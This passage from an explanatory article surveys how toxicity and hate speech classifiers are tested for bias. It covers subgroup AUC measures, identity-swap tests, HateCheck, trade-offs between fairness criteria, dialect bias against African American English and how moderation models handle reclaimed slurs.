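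The measures depend on which group is treated as the subgroup. If it is Christians, the same 16 pairs give a BNSP AUC of 0.81, a sign that the model may miss attacks on Christians. Both interpretations are correct, because the threshold determines which error occurs.

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to the template sentences. The table gives results for Perspective's first version, with the BPSN AUC of the sixth version for comparison.

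| Identity term | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | BPSN AUC, sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The first version of the classifier was good at separating toxic from harmless sentences containing "homosexual". But more than half the time, it gave a harmless sentence with that word a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. The bias was in the opposite direction for "straight", so toxic sentences containing that word sometimes scored too low.

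Templates are simple, so the researchers also collected 1.8 million comments from online forums and had crowd workers label 450,000 of them with the groups each comment discussed. The workers could recognise a reference to gay people in "same-sex marriage", which a search for identity terms would miss. AUCs were lower on the real comments than on the templates, and they differed more between groups.

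Newer studies still use these measures. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), a conventionally trained model had an overall AUC of 0.940, but its BPSN AUC was no higher than 0.825 for comments about white, Black, gay or lesbian, and Muslim people. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) combines the groups' scores on each measure using a generalised mean, which can give more weight to the worst results. A single figure makes models easier to rank but doesn't show which groups a model performs poorly on.

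### Shifts that do not change the ranking

A model can give higher scores to comments about one group without putting any toxic and harmless comments in the wrong order. Borkan and colleagues use a further pair of measures, the average equality gaps, to detect such shifts:

Negative gap = ½ − P(a random harmless background text outscores a random harmless text about the group)

Positive gap = ½ − P(a random toxic background text outscores a random toxic text about the group)

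Both gaps run from −0.5 to 0.5. A positive value means texts about the group tend to score higher, and zero means neither set does. For Muslims in the invented example, the negative gap is 0.5, the maximum, because every harmless comment about Muslims outscores every harmless comment about Christians. In Perspective's first version, "black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 on the templates but a negative gap of 0.26. Harmless sentences with the word tended to score higher than other harmless sentences, though rarely higher than toxic ones. The higher scores may not matter to a site that removes only the highest-scoring comments, but they could affect one that reviews comments in order of their scores.

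None of the five measures catches every difference. All five can look normal when one group's scores are more spread out but have the same average, as long as the scores for toxic and harmless texts still don't overlap.

Calibration is a separate property. Scores are calibrated if they match the observed rate of toxicity, so that about 70% of the texts scored 0.7 are toxic, and they are calibrated within groups if this holds for each group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* reports an average calibration error of 0.013 over all comments, but a significantly larger error for every identity group than for the background. A moderator who trusted the scores would be misled more often on comments about those groups.

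Every measure so far, except the average score, also depends on labels. If annotators wrongly label harmless comments about gay people as toxic, a model that copies their mistakes will appear to have no excess of false positives. Even the average equality gaps need labels to separate toxic texts from harmless ones, but an identity-swap test can work without labels.

### Identity-swap tests

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ask how a prediction would change if a text named a different group. A classifier f satisfies their standard, counterfactual token fairness, if

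|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every version x′ that replaces one identity term with another. The tester chooses ε, the largest difference to tolerate. To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average the difference over all the swaps for a text, then over all the texts.

The original classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" lowered the score to 0.02 with "straight", 0.04 with "Christian", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.46 with "Muslim". The average gap over these four swaps is (0.96 + 0.94 + 0.70 + 0.52) ÷ 4 = 0.78. For short harmless comments from a real forum, tested with a longer list of terms, the average gap was 0.14.

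Equal scores are not always right, however. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. "Black power" and "white power" have very different political meanings. Garg, Perot and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected such pairs to be rarer among harmless comments, so they measured harmless and toxic comments separately and focused on the harmless ones. They also used only comments of up to about ten words, because swaps in longer texts are more likely to produce nonsense.

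Swapping the group named in a comment can change whether the comment is toxic, and a classifier that ignores this can miss toxic comments. Researchers trained one classifier to give nearly the same score whichever group a comment named. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught, and in 27 of these, swapping the group would have changed whether the comment was toxic.

A classifier can also be consistent but wrong. Another version replaced every identity term it recognized with the same placeholder, which made "gay" and "straight" identical as input. It passed the swap test perfectly on those terms, but it scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag both.

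The choice of identity terms also limits these tests. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard lists of these terms largely reflect Western concerns. Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a toxicity score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" only 0.17, a difference that a test would miss if its list left out "Tamilian".

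To find missing words, the researchers analysed 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. For each country, they looked for words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective rated as toxic, then put these words in place of "person" in 33 template sentences, some neutral and some already hostile. A severe insult pushed nearly every template to a high score. For India, words such as "Muslim" and "feminist" had their largest effect on templates with middling scores, which the researchers took as a sign of unwanted bias.

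People in each country then rated how offensive the words were. Indian raters saw no significant difference in offensiveness between the group containing "Muslim" and "feminist" and a group of words that barely affected Perspective's scores. Nigerian raters found the equivalent words for their country more offensive than the researchers had expected. A score pattern can therefore suggest which words to investigate, but people who know local usage need to decide whether the model is wrong.

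### The design of HateCheck

A swap test can show that a model is inconsistent without showing which verdict is correct. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) combined swaps with verified labels in *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. From these they listed 59 abilities that a hate speech detector might need. They kept 29 for which they could write short English texts with clear labels, and left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

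Each ability has its own functional test. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hate speech, such as threats, slurs, dehumanising descriptions and disguised spellings. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hate speech, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. These eleven also include reclaimed slurs, counterspeech, and insults aimed at objects or at people outside protected groups.

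Many of the texts come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled in for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They wrote 3,901 cases, and five trained annotators judged each one. Agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93. The researchers dropped 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. They also dropped every other case from the same templates, so that no group would lose more examples than another. That left 3,728 cases, including 421 matching cases for each group.

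The separate tests can reveal failures that an overall score misses. A classifier built on BERT, an earlier language model, was correct on 35% of the matching cases about women but on 69–74% of those about each other group. Perspective's "identity attack" score was correct on about 80% for every group, but Perspective classified only 4% of statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die" correctly, a serious failure that affected all the groups. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, was also fairly even across groups, correct on 23–28% of cases, largely because it caught only 9% of the hateful ones.

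Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a HateCheck test shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. HateCheck doesn't cover conversations, images, changes in language, or abuse of people for belonging to two groups at once, such as Black women. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages. It drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

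### Within-template excess error

HateCheck's uneven coverage of reclaimed slurs, which inflated one model's apparent bias against Black people, led Wang and Song to compare groups only on the 421 shared templates. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. For each template t and group g, they record an error e(t,g) of 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. The excess error for group g is

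Δ(g) = average over templates of [e(t,g) − average of e(t,h) over the six other groups h]

Suppose a model misses "I really can't stand women like you" but catches the same sentence about the other six groups. The template contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to the average for women and 0 − 1/6 = −1/6 to the average for each other group. If the model misses the sentence for all seven groups, the template contributes zero to every average. Wang and Song calculate the measure separately for hateful and harmless templates. They estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of templates and recalculating it.

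Because the wording and the correct label stay the same within a template, a consistent difference must come from the name of the group. Wang and Song used the measure to show that some current models miss more attacks on women than identically worded attacks on other groups. The seven excess errors always add up to zero, so the measure doesn't show how accurate a model is overall. Researchers need to report it alongside ordinary error rates.

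*When to Invoke* (2026) applies a similar idea to implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without openly hateful words. One of its measures is how much a language model's toxicity judgements vary when only the group named in a template changes. Another is how stable those judgements are across groups. All of the test texts are hateful, so the tests can't detect unequal treatment of harmless speech.

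### Why fairness criteria conflict

A platform usually can't make its classifier treat every group equally on all three of these measures: the share of hate speech against the group that it catches, the share of harmless posts about the group that it wrongly flags, and the share of its flags for the group that are correct.

Suppose a classifier is run on two sets of 1,000 posts, each about a different group. Hateful posts make up 30% of the first set and 10% of the second. In both sets, the classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts and flags 10% of the harmless ones.

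| | First set | Second set | Second set with the first set's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 700 | 900 | 900 |
| Hateful posts caught | 240 | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 70 | 90 | about 23 |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 77% | 47% | 77% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 2.6% |

The error rates are equal, so the classifier satisfies equality of odds. But more than half of the flags in the second set are wrong, compared with fewer than a quarter in the first. To make the flags equally reliable without catching less hate, the platform would have to cut the false positive rate in the second set to about 2.6%. A harmless post in the first set would then be almost four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

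Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this result:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. For the second set, the false positive rate is (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.226 ÷ 0.774) × 0.8 ≈ 0.026. If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives or catches nothing.

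Raising the threshold for the second set would not solve the problem, because the classifier would then catch a smaller share of the hate. The platform could instead equalise precision by letting the classifier flag about 39% of harmless posts in the first set, which would lower precision there to 47% without helping anyone.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. The score's developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equally reliable ratings had to have unequal error rates.

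Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result that doesn't depend on a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Hateful posts have the same average score in each group.
- Harmless posts have the same average score in each group.

The three fairness conditions in Kleinberg and colleagues' work can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier predicts perfectly. They can all hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Their work is about classifying people, but the same mathematics applies to posts.

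If scores are calibrated, the average score in each set must equal that set's base rate, which is 0.3 in the first set and 0.1 in the second. If hateful posts average 0.8 in both sets, they contribute 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the first set's overall average, leaving 0.06 for the harmless posts. Harmless posts make up 70% of that set, so their average score must be 0.06 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.086. The same calculation for the second set gives 0.02 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.022, so harmless posts in the first set must score almost four times as high on average. The difference disappears only if hateful posts always score 1 and harmless posts always score 0.

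Base rates differ between groups in real data. In the forum comments Borkan and colleagues studied, 28% of those about gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 14% of those about women and 8% of all comments. The measures still conflict when hate speech is rare. If 0.6% of posts about one group and 0.2% of posts about another are hateful, equal precision and equal catch rates require a false positive rate about three times as high for the first group.

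Identity-swap fairness can also conflict with equal error rates. Garg, Perot and colleagues reduced their classifier's average swap gap on harmless comments from 0.14 to 0.002. With this change, the average difference between two identity terms in the share of harmless comments passed fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but the average difference in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 8.2 to 11.2 points. This was an experimental result for one kind of classifier, whereas the conflict over base rates is mathematically unavoidable.

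The measures also matter to different people. For someone who posts a harmless comment about a group, the false positive rate is the risk that the comment will be flagged. The false negative rate is the share of hate against the group that gets through. Moderators can use precision to judge how far to trust a flag. A platform has to decide which of these measures to equalise across groups, and whether to treat all groups symmetrically.

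### How often researchers test for fairness

Many studies report none of these measures. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies of automated hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, according to Vergani's summary of the review, *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026). Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

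## Does the verdict depend on who is speaking?

A classifier that receives only text can still treat writers from different groups differently, because groups differ in how they write. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" 0.95. The second sentence is ordinary African American English, a variety common among African Americans, although many don't use it and some other people do. Its speakers often use "ass" for emphasis, without rudeness. A friendly greeting with a form of the n-word scored 0.90, while "What's up, bro!" scored 0.07.

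To find out how a classifier treats writers, rather than the groups they mention, researchers need to know who wrote each text. Twitter accounts rarely state the owner's race, so the first studies estimated dialect from the words in the tweets.

### African American English in early classifiers

The estimates came from a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. They took tweets with location data, looked up the racial makeup of each neighbourhood in the US census, and found the words most associated with each population. The model uses these words to estimate how much of a tweet's language fits each of four demographic categories. A tweet full of words typical of mostly Black neighbourhoods counts as African American English, regardless of who wrote it.

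Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used the model to select 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote "black-aligned" language and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote "white-aligned" language. They then trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets (by Waseem and Hovy, Waseem alone, Golbeck, Founta, and Davidson with other colleagues) and ran the five classifiers on samples of these tweets.

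| Training dataset | Label | Share of black-aligned tweets given the label | Share of white-aligned tweets given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta, 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
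| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The only clear exception was the racism label from Waseem and Hovy's data, which the classifier gave to 0.1% of black-aligned and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets.

Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the study couldn't show how many of the flags were wrong. Sap and colleagues measured false positives on labelled test tweets from two of the same datasets. The classifier trained on Davidson's 2017 data marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. With Founta's data, the false positive rates for the "abusive" label were 26.0% for tweets in African American English and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets. That classifier made the opposite error more often on white-aligned tweets, classifying 30.5% of those that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam as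 normal, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

A difference in base rates probably contributed to the gap in false positive rates, because annotators had labelled tweets in African American English offensive much more often than other tweets. But if the annotators wrongly labelled some harmless tweets offensive because of the dialect, the false positive rates understate how often harmless tweets in that dialect were flagged.

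Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators' judgments depend on who is speaking. They paid crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five workers per tweet in each. Workers saw either the tweet alone, the tweet with its estimated dialect, or the tweet with its author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers who saw only the tweet answered that it could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% when workers knew the dialect and 30.1% when they knew the likely race. Workers who knew the likely race were also less likely to find the tweets offensive themselves (18.0%, compared with 26.9% for those who saw only the tweet). Knowing the dialect had no significant effect on that question.

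The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the dialect. The instructions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some workers may have followed that guidance. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Labels also varied with annotators' own beliefs in later work cited by *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), where those with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

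### How much the estimate and the swearing explain

One objection to these studies is that estimated dialect is a poor guide to race. Sap and colleagues checked this using tweets from survey participants who had stated their race, including 374 African Americans. The correlation between the dialect estimate and being African American was only 0.21. For these tweets, the classifier trained on Davidson's data gave an average probability of being offensive that was 20.0% when the writer was African American and 13.5% when the writer was white. For tweets sorted by estimated dialect, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. There is therefore a gap between Black and white writers even when dialect is not estimated, but it is much smaller than the gap between dialects.

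The estimate may also be partly circular. Davidson and colleagues point out that some words the model uses to recognise black-aligned language may also be words that annotators associate with abuse. Garg and colleagues add that linguists dispute whether anyone can reliably recognise a dialect from written text.

Another objection is that the classifiers react to profanity and slurs, not to dialect as such. A form of the n-word that African Americans often use innocuously appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on Founta's data labelled more than 90% of these tweets hate speech, whichever set they came from. That one word therefore accounts for about 1.9 points of the 5-point gap in hate speech labels:

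(2.25% × 0.912) − (0.15% × 0.930) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

Among tweets that contain the word, the gap between black-aligned and white-aligned tweets disappears or reverses. The classifier trained on Davidson's data labelled 58% of the black-aligned tweets and 65% of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech. But among tweets containing a common sexist slur, the one trained on Founta's data still labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

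Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested profanity more directly. They replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets in African American English with milder words with similar meanings. The share that their classifiers labelled hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20 to 30%. Four kinds of grammatical features typical of the dialect made little difference. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the effect of swearing but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacement words.

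Profanity doesn't fully explain why African American English gets worse scores. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six scoring methods on tweets, YouTube text and transcribed interviews, controlling statistically for grammar, categories of words and meaning. Most still gave worse scores to text with African American English expressions. Subject matter may also contribute. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found topics in Founta's data that were both unusually common in African American English and unusually likely to be labeled abusive.

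Profanity explains part of the gap but does not excuse that part. A classifier that flags words a group ordinarily uses penalises the group's way of speaking.

Newer language models learn from far more text, but little of it may be in this dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found African American language in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Automated filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of text in the dialect.

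### Drag queens and gender-queer writers

LGBTQ people sometimes insult each other playfully, which linguists call mock impoliteness. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, argue that this helps them cope with hostility, and that toxicity scores that ignore this purpose can work against the people they should protect. In one comparison from this early research, a toxicity algorithm used for *New York Times* comments rated tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. The score measures rudeness rather than hate, however, so white nationalists' tweets can score low if they are politely worded.

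Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied reclaimed slurs among gender-queer people, their term for transgender and non-binary people and others outside gender norms. They took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with eight anti-LGBTQ slurs in turn. Six gender-queer annotators judged whether the resulting posts were harmful, first supposing that the writer belonged to the group the slur names and then that the writer did not. The annotators considered 15.5% of the posts harmful from a member of the group and 82.4% from an outsider.

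Some of this difference came from the definition of harm, since most of its criteria applied only to outsiders. Annotators still considered some members' posts harmful, and most of those posts used the slur to refer to someone else.

Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models that are now long outdated (GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral). The systems did worst on 464 posts whose wording, such as "us", made clear that the writer was a member of the group. None had an F1 above 0.24 for finding the harmful posts in this set. However, the recall figures imply that only about 15 of the posts were harmful, and F1 is bound to be low for such a rare category. The reported precision implies that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless posts and Perspective roughly a fifth. Both rates are high, but they differ much more than the two systems' F1 scores of 0.10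 and 0.13 suggest.

The particular slur also influenced the language models more than the annotators. It explained at least 19% of the variation in the models' scores when they had no information about the writer, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgments. The sample exaggerates the errors of one system, Detoxify, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that it had already rated highly toxic.

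### Disagreement within communities: the IYKYK corpus

Dorn and colleagues' annotators mostly agreed with each other, but a larger group judging more varied posts did not. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues present a corpus of 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and a sexist slur for women. Nearly all the posts came from Twitter or from DynaHate, an existing hate speech dataset. Six to nine members of the relevant community annotated the posts for each slur, and each post has judgments from at least five of them.

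The annotators first decided whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming that the writer belonged to the community. They could choose "pride" reclamation, which expresses dignity in belonging to the group; "insular" reclamation, which expresses camaraderie among members; or neither. They then decided whether the use was derogatory, without assuming anything about the writer. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the writer was a member, and if the writer was an outsider. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The first column combines the two kinds of reclamation.

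| Slur | Reclaimed or not | Derogatory or not | Report if the writer is a member | Report if the writer is an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Anti-gay slur | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Sexist slur | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

All of these scores are low. The annotators agreed no more than chance would predict on whether the n-word was reclaimed. Some posts were obscure. Two people gave opposite answers about a tweet containing "a lemonade moment" because one took the phrase as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. The anti-gay slur sometimes meant a cigarette, and the sexist slur sometimes meant a dog.

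Other disagreements reflected people's own experiences. In interviews, a trans participant said they did not reclaim the anti-gay slur because they saw it as cisgender gay men's to reclaim. Participants who discussed the sexist slur had grown up hearing it mainly as an insult and met friendlier uses later, at college or online. The annotators came from networks for AI researchers, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so their views don't represent those communities. But if people with similar education disagree this much, a wider sample probably would too.

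Chance and colleagues also compared Perspective's identity attack score with the share of annotators who wanted each post reported. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the writer was a member and 0.14 if the writer was an outsider. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if outsiders had written them, and it gave none of them less than 0.40. For the sexist slur, its scores were slightly closer to the judgments about members (an average difference of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for outsiders).

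### Eight language models on reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) used the corpus to evaluate possible replacements for Perspective. It tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), with Perspective as a baseline. All are older than the current frontier, and most of the open models have only seven to nine billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the best current models would do.

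Chance and Chang asked the models that could answer in words to classify each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. For the others, they converted the output, so that an "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 counted as "derogatory". They compared the answers with the majority view of the community annotators, which was "reclaimed" for about 59% of posts.

Cohen's kappa between the systems and the majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. Agreement was highest for the sexist slur and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every system scored below zero and the best, Llama 3, reached 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. As a group, moderation systems did no better than general-purpose models.

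WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs and nearly every derogatory use. It was built to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, but a platform that removed every post it flagged would remove all the reclaimed speech in this corpus. Llama Guard 3 also flagged most reclaimed uses of the n-word and the anti-gay slur, almost always as hate. Its policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, which a friendly use of a reclaimed slur doesn't do.

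The results for the n-word need more caution. The annotators agreed no better than chance on whether a given use was reclaimed, so their majority view is an unreliable standard, and even a very good model might not match it. A kappa based on 100 posts also has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. WildGuard fails however the posts are labeled, because it flags nearly everything and so can't separate reclaimed from derogatory uses.

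The models' explanations also suggest that they had less information to draw on for the n-word. When they explained why a use of the anti-gay slur was reclaimed, they often mentioned LGBTQ people. For the n-word, they referred only to unnamed "communities" until the prompt mentioned group membership. Chance and Chang suggest that such systems serve Black users worst, though they say their results can't establish why.

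#### What added definitions changed

Chance and Chang then gave the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. They did not vary the prompt for Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, which they consider impossible to steer this way.

The improvements don't necessarily mean the models understood the posts better. For ShieldGemma, the researchers added a sentence to its hate speech policy exempting reclaimed language. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, so lowering scores for both kinds of use raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64 but made it more likely to miss real attacks.

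Adding definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The explanations began to repeat words from the definitions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", in similar terms for all three slurs. Earlier explanations had more often cited details of a post, such as its emojis. On the harder task of choosing which of eight contexts a slur appeared in, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 40% with definitions, while WildChat's fell from 28% to 5%.

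The new prompt for the models that answered in words also included an instruction to assume that the writer belonged to the community, as the annotators had done. The original prompt contained nothing about the writer. Some of the improvement may have come from this assumption rather than from the definitions, and the experiment can't separate the two. The figures for Omni-Moderation come from a set-up that produced written answers, so they may not describe the category scores that most users of the service receive.

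### Should a system know who is writing?

If a slur is friendly from one person and hateful from another, a system can't reliably classify it without information about the writer. Dorn and colleagues' figures show how much that information could help. If a platform received 200 posts like those in their dataset, half from members of the group and half from outsiders, about 98 would be harmful. The chance that a post is harmful is therefore about 49% when the writer's membership is unknown, compared with 15.5% for a known member and 82.4% for a known outsider.

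Older models did not make full use of information about the writer. When Dorn and colleagues told LLaMA 2 that a member had written a post, its precision on members' posts barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.18. It rose to 0.40 only when they also supplied four worked examples with reasoning. Stating the writer's status alone raised GPT-3.5's F1 on outsiders' posts from 0.72 to 0.81. Part of the benefit therefore came from treating outsiders more strictly rather than treating members more leniently.

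A platform can learn a writer's identity by asking or by inferring it, and both are risky. Asking means collecting data on race, sexual orientation or gender identity, which could endanger people who are not open about them if the data leaked or a government demanded it. Inferring these traits creates the same danger, and the person may never know it was done. Chance and colleagues reject predicting writers' identities to improve moderation because it supports surveillance. Garg and colleagues raise a similar concern about dialect detection, which can act as a proxy for race. Dialect detection would also make many mistakes, because estimated dialect is only weakly related to stated race. An African American who writes standard English would get no benefit, while a white user who imitates the dialect would.

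People can also lie about being members. If 20 of the 100 outsiders in the example falsely claimed to be members, the share of harmful posts among self-declared members would rise from 15.5% to 27%. If 50 did, it would be 38%. The claim would still carry some information, but exempting everyone who makes it would protect the outsiders most determined to use the slur. Checking claims would mean demanding proof of race or sexuality, which is more intrusive than asking.

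Telling a model the speaker's identity can also trigger the bias that this information is meant to correct. Haq and Saldías asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never when the request was worded in African American English. The study tested chatbot answers rather than moderation decisions, and it represented the dialect with a single invented sentence. Still, the result is a reason to test how a writer's identity affects a moderation model's decisions before giving the model that information.

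Even accurate information about the speaker would leave hard cases. Members of a group can use a slur to demean other members, and a trans woman and a gay man may disagree about which of them can reclaim a particular word. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user directs the n-word at a Black user, and whether the relationship between them should matter. Knowing both users' races isn't enough to decide this, but reading their earlier messages to each other might be.

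Platforms can use some of this context without recording anyone's identity. A post may make clear that the writer belongs to the group, and a reply may show that the two people are friends. The models that Dorn and colleagues tested were poor at using such clues, and it is unclear whether current models are better. Chance and Chang recommend automating only decisions that don't depend on who is speaking and sending the rest to human reviewers, with the affected communities helping to write the rules. This avoids a database of identities, but reviewers who see only the text face the same uncertainty as the IYKYK annotators, and two reviewers may well reach opposite decisions about the same post.

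## When is a sentence about a group discriminatory?

Many sentences that demean a group contain no slur, so a reviewer has no single word to focus on. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Taken literally, the sentence recommends keeping standards where they are. But a speaker has little reason to say it unless they think hiring more women would mean accepting worse candidates, so most listeners take it to imply that women are less qualified.

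A sentence uses discriminatory framing when it implies that a group is inferior, threatening or undeserving, with or without a slur. The wording alone often doesn't show whether a sentence does this. Suppose a fire service proposes an easier fitness test for women. Someone who thinks women are worse at the job objects, and a female firefighter objects in the same words because she thinks women can pass the existing test. A classifier that receives only the sentence can't tell the two objections apart.

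### Claims about a group and claims about some of its members

Sentences like "Norwegians are terrible tippers" don't state how many members of the group they cover. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true, although most mosquitoes don't carry it. A waiter who writes the sentence about Norwegians may mean that they are stingy by nature, or he may be complaining about the three tables he served that evening. Adding "some" would narrow his claim, but a reader might still wonder why he mentioned nationality.

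Meta's bans on the most serious attacks don't apply to content about less than half of a group, so Meta has to decide how many people a sentence about a group covers. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, examined this rule in a case about an image posted by a German Facebook page. Text on the image said that Germany needed no more "gang rape specialists" and blamed the Green Party's immigration policy. According to the Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), Meta's internal guidance is to leave a post up if it is unclear whether it refers to more than half of the group. Meta left this one up because it could have referred to all, most or some migrants. A majority of the Board thought that without a qualifier such as "some" or "too many", the phrase covered immigrants in general. A minority thought the post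 neither stated nor implied that most immigrants were rapists.

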